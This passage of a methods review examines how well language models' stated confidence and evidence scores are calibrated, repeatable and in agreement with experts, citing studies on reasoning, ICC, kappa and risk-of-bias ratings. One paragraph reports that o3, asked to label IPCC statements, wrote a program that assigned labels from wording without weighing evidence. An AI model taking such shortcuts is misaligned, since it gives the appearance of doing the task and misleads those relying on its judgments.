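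Stated confidence may instead reflect a model's commitment to its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model decided whether to show its answer to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran tested four reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, on four benchmarks. In 15 of the 16 combinations, confidence was a better predictor of whether the model showed its answer than of whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.16, similar to the 0.13 for models that answered without reasoning.

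Such a difference could arise even if confidence reflected only the evidence for an answer. If a model shows every answer it rates above 70, the rating predicts the decision perfectly but correctness imperfectly. For the models without reasoning, Kumaran tested this by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This check is less convincing for reasoning models, because the probability of the final answer token captures little of the uncertainty in a long chain of thought.

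### Better calibration as reasoning unfolds

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets covering trivia, maths and other subjects, and chose one of ten confidence levels for each answer. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

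Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain this. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered 57.0% correctly, compared with 64.0% for its counterpart GLM-4. GLM-Z1 still had the lower calibration error (an ECE of 0.209 against 0.246) and separated right answers from wrong ones better (an AUROC of 0.721 against 0.643).

Yoon and colleagues also cut off each chain of thought at 10% intervals, starting from 0%, and had the model give an answer and a confidence level at each point. On the factual questions, the reasoning models' calibration generally improved steadily as the chain got longer. The other models showed no consistent improvement, and some got worse.

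To find out which parts of the reasoning mattered, they removed different parts from the chains of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. These are the results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

| Reasoning in the prompt | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and changes of mind | 0.161 | 0.734 |
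| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

When the reasoning only supported the final answer, the stated confidence was about as badly calibrated as with no reasoning, which fits the idea of early commitment. The results also show that the reasoning text affects the stated confidence, since the model and questions stayed the same. However, another model, GPT-4.1, did most of the editing, and a chain with its doubts removed may differ from one that the model wrote without doubts.

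For a score based on evidence, this suggests asking the model for the best case against the conclusion and for other explanations of the results. Asking it to reflect on its own confidence seems less useful. Prompting alone may bring some of the benefit. When Yoon and colleagues gave models three examples of reasoning that explored alternatives, ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 for GLM-4 and from 0.135 to 0.091 for Qwen2.5-32B.

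### Longer reasoning about climate and health

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion on a task closer to rating evidence. They used statements from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which labels its confidence in a statement by the quality and quantity of the evidence and how far experts agree. They gave models 300 statements without the labels and asked them to choose low, medium, high or very high confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the experts 48.7% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

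For a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Lacombe and colleagues varied the reasoning budget, which is the number of tokens the model may use to reason:

| Reasoning budget | Labels matching the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| 64–192 tokens | 45.0% at best |
| 768 tokens | 35.7% |
| 24,576 tokens (the maximum) | 41.7% |

The model's labels also became more overconfident. On average, they were 6% above the experts' labels without reasoning and 21.3% above them with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. In a second test, the model predicted how the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified substances and other exposures by their cancer risk. Accuracy was 66.9% without reasoning, 62.4% once the model began to reason, and 62.2% at the maximum budget.

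The evidence that longer reasoning does harm is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The drop on climate statements from 41.7% to 35.7% is a difference of 18 statements, or about 1.5 standard errors assuming the two runs are independent. The model did no worse with the maximum reasoning budget than with no reasoning. The 4.5-point drop on cancer is slightly stronger evidence, at about 2.2 standard errors if the test used all 1,053 exposures in the dataset. Both sets of results come from one model.

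With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the climate statements rose from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than longer reasoning. But the IPCC's online reports print the confidence label directly after each of these statements, so the model may simply have found the labels. A better test would give the model the underlying studies and block access to the IPCC reports.

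A model can also do fairly well on this task without weighing any evidence. When OpenAI's o3 received all 300 statements at once, it wrote a short program that assigned labels based on their wording, such as "high" for statements containing "very likely". The program matched the experts' labels 40.7% of the time, almost as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash did without reasoning.

### Does the task explain the conflict?

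Yoon and colleagues mostly compared models that reason with models that don't, and treated confidence as the chance that the model's own answer was right. Lacombe and colleagues changed how long one model could reason, and had it guess a confidence label that described the strength of evidence. The two studies don't really disagree about length. When Yoon and colleagues made models reason for longer by adding "Wait" at the end of the chain, calibration didn't reliably improve.

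In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested the same models on several kinds of task. The table compares Qwen2.5-32B with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a version trained on long chains of thought.

| Test | Accuracy: Qwen2.5 | Accuracy: R1-Distill | ECE: Qwen2.5 | ECE: R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 9.7% | 65.7% | 0.752 | 0.240 |
| Graduate-level science | 39.4% | 62.6% | 0.411 | 0.217 |
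| SimpleQA (facts) | 5.3% | 7.3% | 0.623 | 0.702 |
| FreshQA (facts) | 35.2% | 36.3% | 0.438 | 0.483 |

Reasoning seems to help when a model can work out the answer and hurt when it has to recall a fact. The large fall in ECE in maths, though, could come almost entirely from better answers. If a model always gave 90% confidence, its ECE would fall from 0.80 to 0.24 as its accuracy rose from 9.7% to 65.7%. AUROC in maths rose from 0.695 to 0.813, so the reasoning model's confidence scores also separated right answers from wrong ones better.

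The factual results have a different problem. Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only for questions that a model tried to answer. Qwen2.5 declined 2,492 questions across the two factual tests, and R1-Distill declined 76. R1-Distill therefore gave confidence scores for many questions that Qwen2.5 skipped, and these were probably harder.

Yoon and colleagues tested the same two models on TriviaQA, which also consists of factual questions, and the ECE fell from 0.129 to 0.042. The difference between factual and reasoning questions therefore can't fully explain the conflict. Difficulty may explain more of it, because both models answered over 70% of TriviaQA questions correctly but under 8% of SimpleQA questions.

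My best reading of these results, though unproven, is that reasoning helps a model judge information it already has but can't replace information it lacks. The climate task fits this pattern because the model is given a statement but none of the studies behind it. A model that scores a body of evidence has the studies in its prompt, so reasoning has a better chance of helping, but none of these experiments tests that case directly.

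### The 47-question study

Hiremath and Hiremath's experiment is too weak to settle the matter. They asked Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions, using four prompts that called for different amounts of reasoning. They also tested a larger model, but only without reasoning. Of their 1,368 requests, 574 (42%) produced a valid response to a trick question. Uncertain responses may have been more likely to be excluded, since a model that hedges might not give a number.

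| Reasoning | Accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Brief | 0.732 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 0.653 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Thorough | 0.739 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

Calibration, as measured by the reported ECE, was worst with brief reasoning (0.104) and best with thorough reasoning (0.015), so the results don't support a general claim that more reasoning causes overconfidence.

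The last two columns also can't both be right if they describe the same responses. With cₖ as the mean confidence in group k and fₖ as the share of right answers,

|Σ (nₖ / N)(cₖ − fₖ)| ≤ Σ (nₖ / N)|cₖ − fₖ|

The left side is the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, and the right side is the ECE. Gaps in different groups can cancel out on the left but not on the right, so the ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap. With thorough reasoning, the ECE should be at least 0.245, not 0.015. If the gaps are correct and the ECE figures are wrong, every amount of reasoning reduced overconfidence compared with no reasoning.

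### Results on newer models

*TRAPSBench* (2026) tests models on questions about videos, including questions that can't be answered from the video. This somewhat resembles evidence synthesis, because the model has the evidence in front of it and must recognise when it isn't enough. Allowing Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason improved its ability to decline unanswerable questions by 4 to 13 percentage points. For the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, reducing the reasoning budget changed the calibration score by only 0.002. However, 96% of its unsupported answers relied on something it had made up about the video when it reasoned less, compared with 87% when it reasoned more. The paper concludes that the benefit depends on how a model learned to reason.

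Finlay and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a reward only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.9%, but the AUROC of its confidence fell from 0.644 to 0.502, which is no better than chance. When they also rewarded accurate confidence before and after reasoning, the AUROC was 0.806 and accuracy was 78.0%. Zeng and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning were usually better calibrated than those trained only on examples of reasoning, so training for correct answers doesn't always make confidence less reliable.

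Reasoning models also tend to use only the top of the scale. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on maths problems. Fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence score below 0.5, and the scores clustered at a few high values even for wrong answers. Recalibration can lower these scores but can't separate two answers that received the same score.

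Further training can fix part of the problem. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* used the probe's estimates to train Qwen3-14B to state better confidence. The model's ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on questions like those in training and from 0.542 to 0.113 on others. Most people who build an evidence score use a model without training it further, so they would have to test whether its reasoning helps on their own task.

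### Why reasoning narrows the spread of scores

Users normally see only one score, often the most likely one, but the model's probabilities for all possible scores contain more information. Suppose a model scores one text 6 with probability 0.5, 7 with probability 0.3 and 8 with probability 0.2. It scores another text 6 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 6 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 6.7 and 5.6.

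Reasoning tends to concentrate these probabilities on one value, because the model has already written an argument for a particular score. Suppose that half of all chains of thought about a drug stress its large effect and lead to a score of 7, while the other half stress disagreement between the trials and lead to a 3. After any one chain, nearly all the probability is on 7 or on 3, so the score looks certain. Across many chains, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2. In general,

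total variance = average variance within a chain + variance between the chains' average scores

A single run shows only the variance within its own chain.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured how much a model's score distribution narrows when it reasons before scoring. The models scored chatbot responses from 1 to 9. With scores rescaled to 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution was 0.039 with reasoning and 0.103 without. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.060 with and 0.101 without.

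They then tested how often each model gave the higher score to the response that people preferred, counting ties as half. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses.

| Model | Reasoning | Most likely score | Average score | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1% | 87.4% | 2.3 points |
| GPT-4o | No | 84.0% | 88.0% | 4.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 69.6% | 72.7% | 3.1 points |
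| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 72.2% | 79.3% | 7.1 points |

Averaging helped in every row, and it helped more without reasoning. Most of the gain without reasoning came from breaking ties. Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs, and a tie counts as 50% correct. On those pairs, the average score picked the preferred response 69% of the time. That adds 0.35 × 19, or about 6.7 points, close to the full gain of 7.1. Averaging therefore mainly improved the ranking here, and these accuracy figures don't show whether an average score is meaningful as a probability.

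Reasoning did help smaller models when they chose directly between two responses instead of scoring each one. With averaging, it raised Llama's accuracy on that task from 68.6% to 74.2%. Wang and colleagues tested only one reasoning prompt in each setting, which asked for a brief explanation, and their models are now old. Their results are a reason to compare scoring with and without reasoning rather than to drop reasoning altogether.

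Many providers don't show users their models' token probabilities. Someone who wants both written reasoning and the spread of scores can run several chains of thought on the same evidence and average the results. This captures the variance between chains but takes more compute, and Wang and colleagues didn't test it.

### Separating the rubric from the reasoning

An early study of grading suggested that reasoning works best with a rubric. *Applying large language models and chain-of-thought for automatic scoring* (Lee, Latif and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on grading students' science answers. With step-by-step reasoning and no graded examples, accuracy was 55.3%, and adding the rubric and the context of the question raised it to 68.3%. On one task, the share of "proficient" answers that the model graded correctly rose from 27.5% to 68.3%.

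The prompt gained the context and the rubric together, so the comparison can't show how much the rubric contributed. It also doesn't show whether the rubric would have worked as well without reasoning. DrugKLM's ablation has a related problem because it changed the reasoning and the scoring rule together.

A two-by-two experiment would separate the effects. One model would score the same bodies of evidence with each of four prompts, and experts would rate that evidence independently. The numbers below are invented. They are average distances from the experts' scores on a scale from 0 to 100, so lower is better.

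| | Score only | Reasoning, then score |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 20 | 18 |
| Rubric | 14 | 9 |

Here the rubric alone reduces the error by 6 points, reasoning alone by 2, and the two together by 11, which is 3 more than the sum of the separate effects. A study with only the right-hand column would show that the rubric reduces the error by 9 points, but not that some of this reduction depends on reasoning.

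All four conditions have to use the same evidence, scale and model settings, except for whether the model reasons. Web search should be off because the model might otherwise find a published rating. Many current models reason without showing it even when a prompt asks for only a number, so the experiment needs a model whose reasoning can be switched off. In the condition with a rubric and no reasoning, the model should return only the overall score, because ratings for each criterion would be a form of written reasoning.

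A fifth condition would also be useful, in which the model reads the rubric, gives its score and then explains it. If these scores are as accurate as those given after reasoning, the reasoning may help readers but isn't making the scores more accurate.

Testing whether the rubric and reasoning reinforce each other takes more bodies of evidence than testing whether reasoning helps on average. In the invented example, reasoning reduces the error by 3.5 points on average. If the errors in the four conditions vary independently with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 65 bodies of evidence would give an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the extra 3-point reduction from combining reasoning with the rubric would take about 350.

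## Checking repeatability and agreement with experts

Repeatability is the easiest property to test, so it makes sense to start there. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Score every body of evidence at least five times with exactly the same prompt, in a new session each time.
2. Change the order of the trials and, in a separate test, the order of the rubric's criteria.
3. Change the wording in ways that shouldn't matter. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), for example, includes prompts that ask a model to "assess", "grade" or "score" a journal article but are otherwise the same.
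4. Run the original prompt on another version of the model.

Each changed condition also needs several runs, because a single run can't separate the effect of the change from ordinary variation. These invented scores for the zinc evidence show what to report for each item:

| Condition | Five scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 70, 72, 70, 75, 68 | 71 | 2.6 |
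| Trials in reverse order | 62, 66, 63, 65, 64 | 64 | 1.6 |
| "Grade" instead of "score" | 71, 69, 73, 70, 72 | 71 | 1.6 |
| Newer model version | 80, 81, 80, 79, 80 | 80 | 0.7 |

The new wording makes no difference here, but reversing the trials lowers the mean by 7 points. The newer model's scores have the smallest spread but are 9 points higher, so they aren't comparable with scores from the old version.

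The standard deviation also shows how far apart two drugs' scores must be before the difference is likely to be more than run-to-run variation. If two drugs deserve the same score and both have a standard deviation of 2.6, their single-run scores will differ by up to 1.96 × √2 × 2.6, or about 7 points, in 95% of cases. Averaging five runs per drug reduces this to about 3 points.

Setting a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero reduces variation between runs but doesn't always remove it. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same answers three times at temperature zero, and 94% of the scores were identical in all three runs. Agreement between two judges was much lower, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.627 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Repeating the scoring with one model therefore gives little idea of how the scores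 would change with a different model.

### The intraclass correlation

Researchers often summarise repeatability with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. In its simplest form, it is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance within items)

Suppose repeated scores for the same drug have a standard deviation of 5. If the drugs' average scores have a standard deviation of 20, the ICC is 400 / 425, or 0.94. If the drugs are all similar and their averages have a standard deviation of only 5, the ICC is 25 / 50, or 0.50, even though the scorer is just as noisy.

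*Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) reports that four human graders had an ICC of 0.88 on ten physics exam answers, but only 0.28 on the three middling ones. Three answers are very few, but the same problem can arise with drug evidence. A test set of excellent and terrible candidates will give a high ICC, even if the scorer can't reliably rank the plausible ones in the middle.

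An ICC can describe one run or the average of several. The two are related by

ICCₖ = k × ICC₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC₁)

where k is the number of runs. Three human readers in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) had an ICC of 0.621 for one reader's score of how well essays were organised. For the average of all three readers, the formula gives 0.831, which is also the published figure. Anyone who plans to use a single score needs the first number.

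Scores can often change slightly between runs even when the single-run ICC is high. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) reports three runs on 996 student answers. GPT had a single-run ICC of 0.935, but its scores matched exactly only 36.1% of the time on average. The mean difference was 0.242 on a 0-to-4 scale. Some versions of the ICC also ignore constant shifts, so they would not reveal that a newer model had added 9 points to every drug's score.

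### Kappa and how it can be low when agreement is high

For labels such as "low" and "high", the usual measure is Cohen's kappa. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose a model and an expert each label 100 bodies of evidence "adequate" or "poor". In both rows below they agree on 90.

| Labels | Both "adequate" | Only the model says "adequate" | Only the expert says "adequate" | Both "poor" | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
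|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "adequate" | 89 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Evenly split | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the first row, each rater assigns "adequate" 94 times. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree in 88.7% of cases (0.94² + 0.06²). Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.11. In the second row, chance agreement is only 50%.

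Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently from kappa and falls much less when one label dominates. The kappa of 0.11 and the AC1 of 0.89 are both correct but suggest opposite conclusions, so it is best to publish the full table of labels. In the first row, at least one rater called the evidence poor in 11 cases, and both did in only one. If the purpose is to find poor evidence, the low kappa is the better guide.

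Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale. With three levels, linear weights count a miss by one level as half an agreement, and quadratic weights count it as three quarters. Gwet's AC2 is the weighted version of AC1. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea of kappa to more than two raters, or more than two runs of one model.

### Clinical summaries scored five times

In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) tested repeatability and agreement with experts on the same texts. Medical students had written 122 short summaries of virtual patients, and two experts had agreed on scores for each using a rubric with six criteria. Four models scored every summary five times with each of four prompts. The prompts came with or without three graded examples, and with or without an instruction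 to think step by step.

In the table, repeatability is Fleiss' kappa across the five runs, and agreement is the average of Gwet's AC1 and AC2 against the experts' scores. The arrows show the change when the prompt asked for reasoning.

| Model | Repeatability, no examples | Agreement, no examples | Repeatability, with examples | Agreement, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.70 → 0.77 |
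| GPT-4o | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.58 → 0.58 | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.67 → 0.72 |
| Mistral Large | 0.66 → 0.91 | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.73 → 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 → 0.39 | 0.52 → 0.54 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.57 → 0.64 |

Without examples, asking for reasoning made the scores from GPT-4o and Mistral Large far more repeatable but did not increase their agreement with the experts. With examples, asking for reasoning raised agreement for all four models, by 0.05 to 0.12, and had little effect on repeatability except for Mistral 7B.

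These results don't show the effect of a written chain of thought, because Stadler and colleagues told the models to return only the scores. Adding "Let's think step by step" was therefore closer to a small change in wording. In the prompts with examples, the step-by-step versions also explained how to score each example, which could account for the whole gain in agreement.

Claude was the most repeatable model, but Mistral Large agreed more closely with the experts. With the plainest prompt, Claude gave the same scores every time and had an agreement of 0.63 with the experts, while Mistral Large changed its scores more often and had an agreement of 0.82. *iRULER* (2026), a tool for scoring essays, shows a similar gap. Its scores for language use had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92 across five runs, but their average had a weighted kappa of only 0.66 with expert scores.

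Stadler and colleagues also report ICCs of at least 0.88 for every model and prompt, but for the average of five runs. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4o's ICC of 0.92 implies about 0.70 for a single run, which is much closer to its Fleiss' kappa of 0.59. They suggest that the gap between ICC and kappa might come from models using the scale differently from experts, but this can't explain it because neither figure uses the experts' scores.

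The five runs for each condition took place within an hour or two, so they don't test whether scores drift over weeks. Stadler and colleagues don't report how well the two experts agreed before settling their differences, which they list as a limitation. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether 0.85 is close to the best possible result.

### Sixty repetitions and averages of thirty

Five runs can miss rare changes in a model's answers. If a model gives an unusual answer 2% of the time, five runs have about a 10% chance of including it, and 60 runs have about a 70% chance. When Marques-Cruz and colleagues repeated their test 60 times, only 11% of the systematic reviews had any inconsistent answers. A single average would hide the fact that the inconsistency was limited to these reviews, so the spread for each item matters. A team could send only the unstable 11% to a person.

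The same model, fine-tuned on 300 human assessments, had a kappa of 0.90 with human reviewers on 100 other reviews. Answering its yes/no checklist was easier than rating a whole body of evidence.

Repetition can also improve the score. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, describe earlier work in which the average of 30 ChatGPT scores for a journal article tracked expert scores better than a single score did. Averaging over runs, like averaging over token probabilities, can separate two articles that would usually get the same score.

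Averaging removes random error, so its benefit depends on how noisy one run is. If r₁ is the correlation between one run and the expert scores, the expected correlation for the average of k runs is

rₖ = r₁ × √(ICCₖ / ICC₁)

With r₁ = 0.50 and a single-run ICC of 0.60, averaging five runs gives a correlation of 0.61, and averaging thirty gives 0.64. Most of the gain comes from the first few runs, and even an unlimited number couldn't raise the correlation above 0.65. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

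Thelwall and Yang tried two shortcuts for scoring 96,800 articles from a UK research assessment with ChatGPT. Weighting each possible score by its token probability did slightly better than averaging the scores from five runs. Asking ChatGPT to state the percentage chance of each score did substantially worse.

The officials who ran the assessment had destroyed the scores for individual articles, so Thelwall and Yang used each department's average instead. A model could match these averages partly by favouring the topics that strong departments study. In *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (2024), the correlation between ChatGPT's scores and the averages rose with more runs in every health and life science field except clinical medicine, the field closest to drug evidence. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) found that reasoning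 models did about as well as others of similar size but took roughly five to ten times as long. The models were given only titles and abstracts, which may have left the reasoning models little to reason about.

### Risk of bias in trials

The closest large body of research on agreement is about risk of bias, the first of GRADE's reasons for rating evidence down. Cochrane has two tools for assessing it, RoB 1 and the newer, more complicated RoB 2. Both sort trials into low risk, high risk and a middle category.

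Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, compared GPT-4o's overall ratings with those in Cochrane reviews for 75 trials, using RoB 1:

| Cochrane reviewers | GPT-4o: low | GPT-4o: unclear | GPT-4o: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Unclear | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| High | 12 | 13 | 28 |

They agreed on 38 trials, or 50.7%. Chance agreement was 37.1%, so kappa is 0.22. The same table gives a weighted kappa of 0.29 with linear weights and 0.35 with quadratic weights, so a published weighted kappa is hard to interpret without knowing which weights were used. Cochrane's reviewers rated 53 trials high risk, so a program that always answered "high" would have agreed with them 70.7% of the time, with a kappa of zero.

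GPT-4o was more lenient than the reviewers in 30 of the 37 disagreements, possibly because it was given only the methods section of each trial report, while the reviewers could use the full report and the trial's protocol. Agreement was higher on randomisation alone, at 78.7%. Rose and colleagues note that the model may have memorised some published Cochrane ratings.

Three other studies used RoB 2. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 trials with RoB 2 and another 100 with RoB 1. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3 on 50 trials with the original review authors and a new panel. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and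 colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 40 trials with Cochrane's ratings and a trained panel.

| Study | Model and humans | Humans and humans | Model and itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues, RoB 1 | 50.7% | 16% to 81% in earlier studies | 74.7% |
| Nyrhi and colleagues, RoB 2 | κ 0.06 to 0.13 | κ 0.15 to 0.20 is typical | κ 0.34 to 0.52 |
| Gandhi and colleagues, RoB 2 | κ 0.14 with review authors, 0.23 with the panel | κ 0.36 between authors and panel, 0.56 within the panel | – |
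| Huang and colleagues, RoB 2 | 65.2% with Cochrane, 74.2% with the panel | About 82% between Cochrane and panel | 85.2% |

The figures for Gandhi and colleagues are for the overall rating, and those for Huang and colleagues are averages over the separate domains. On RoB 2, the models usually agreed with people less than people agreed with one another, though agreement among people was also low. On RoB 1, the four models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested had kappas of 0.27 to 0.39 with the published ratings, below the usual level for trained reviewers.

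Gandhi and colleagues found that o3 was stricter than people, rating 34% of trials high risk, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the review authors. In RoB 2, the overall rating is at least as severe as the worst of five domains, so one extra concern can change it. This may be why o3 did relatively better on individual domains. Across all ratings, o3's median kappa with the panel was 0.33, slightly above the review authors' 0.28.

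Claude's results also depended on which experts it was compared with. Huang and colleagues report that some Cochrane reviewers assumed proper randomisation because an experienced team had run the trial. The new panel judged only what the article reported, as Claude did. The panel's ratings of six other trials had also guided the wording of the prompt, which probably brought Claude's ratings closer to the panel's.

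### Strength-of-evidence ratings in cancer research

*Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (Kokkas, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to scoring evidence as a whole. The study used 24 papers on whether a virus resembling one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. Three experts and four models answered the same questions about each paper and rated the strength of its evidence from 1 to 5.

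At least two of the three experts gave the same answer to 92% of the multiple-choice questions. Random answers would also produce high agreement on this measure. At least two of three experts must match when a question has two options, and they would match 78% of the time by chance when it has three equally likely options. Krippendorff's alpha for the experts was only 0.34. Kokkas and colleagues considered alpha misleading with so few raters per question and designed their own measures.

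The main test added a model to the group of experts and checked whether average agreement fell. It fell significantly with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not with GPT-5 or GPT-5 Nano. Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave clearly higher ratings than the experts on the 1–5 scales and on a score for how many causal criteria a paper met.

This test can miss a real difference between a model and the experts. Three experts form three pairs, and adding a model creates three more. If the experts match each other 80% of the time and the model matches each expert 60% of the time, average agreement falls by only 10 points, to 70%, which is half of the real gap. With 24 papers, a result that isn't significant is consistent with GPT-5 being equivalent to an expert, but doesn't show that it is.

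### Confidence bands compared with expert ratings

In *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement*, Vossler, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared a model's confidence with expert opinion. Their system read patient records at a San Francisco hospital, suggested avoidable reasons for long stays and unplanned readmissions, and gave a confidence for each. Clinicians then rated the same reasons from 1 to 5. The table covers the reasons that every reviewer rated and counts two ratings as matching if they are within one point.

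| Task | Reasons | Model and human | Human and human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stays | 18 | 77.8% | 72.6% |
| Readmissions | 20 | 65.0% | 72.5% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Matching within one point is a generous standard, since two people choosing at random on a five-point scale would meet it 52% of the time. Exact agreement for long stays was only 33.3% between model and human and 31.5% between humans.

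Experts gave higher average ratings to reasons in higher confidence bands, so the confidence scores were somewhat informative. But the same score corresponded to different ratings in the two tasks. The average rating reached the neutral value of 3 at a confidence of about 70% for long stays and 50% to 59% for readmissions. Vossler and colleagues call their plots of ratings against confidence calibration curves, but the plots compare confidence with experts' opinions, not with how often the reasons were true.

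The reviewers saw the model's reasoning and evidence before they rated each reason, which may have moved their ratings closer to the model's. They also rated only reasons the model had found, so the test doesn't measure how many the model missed.

### AI judges that no physician has checked

High agreement between models can be mistaken for validation. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) is a benchmark of 65 clinical questions from 50 recent Cochrane reviews. AI agents search the literature and answer each question, and an AI judge marks the answers against a rubric covering effect size, GRADE certainty, harms and citations.

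A second judge from another model family agreed with the first on 94% of 8,047 decisions, with a kappa of 0.879. Physicians are still reviewing the rubrics and have not graded any of the answers yet. Gumus has set aside 52 answers for physicians to grade without knowing which model wrote them.

The judges also disagreed on one rule, a four-point penalty for citing an irrelevant source. On a subset of 169 answers, the second judge applied it to 43% and the first to 1%. Most rubrics have only 10 to 12 points, so this was enough to change the rankings. When the agents could find the Cochrane review, the first judge's scores didn't clearly separate any two agents, but the second judge's scores separated three pairs. The judges differed on whether an indirect source counts as irrelevant, and a third AI judge can't settle this because it depends on what the rubric ought to mean.

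Models can share tendencies that experts don't. In the study by Kokkas and colleagues, the models' scores agreed with one another more than the experts' scores did, so adding more AI judges might raise apparent agreement without bringing the scores closer to expert opinion.

### Experts as a ceiling

Disagreement among experts limits how high a model can score on an agreement test. Suppose each expert's rating combines a view that all experts share with independent personal variation, and two experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.50. A model that perfectly reproduced the shared view would have a correlation of √0.50, or about 0.71, with any one expert, which is higher than the correlation between two experts.

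Averaging several experts' ratings raises this ceiling because their personal variation partly cancels out. A fair test of the experts themselves would leave each one out of the consensus used to judge them. *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for sports and health coaching, compares each expert with a consensus based partly on that expert's own ratings, and warns that the result doesn't measure independent agreement between experts.

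In *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, a letter about an earlier risk-of-bias study, Sahu (2026) objects to treating Cochrane's ratings as the correct answers because agreement among experienced reviewers using RoB 2 was low (overall kappa 0.16).

Better agreement among experts wouldn't solve this, because experts can share a mistake. For example, Guyatt and colleagues cite antidepressant trials with negative or questionable results, most of which were either never published or published as if they were positive. If a panel of experts and a model read only the published reports, they could agree perfectly that the evidence was strong and consistent, but the unpublished trials would show that both were overconfident.

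## Turning scores into probabilities

A repeatable score that agrees with expert ratings can still be misleading if read as a probability. One remedy is recalibration, which fits a map from raw scores to probabilities using cases with known outcomes.

It is worth looking at the raw scores first, because models tend to use only a few of the available numbers, mostly high ones.

### Why scores bunch at a few high values

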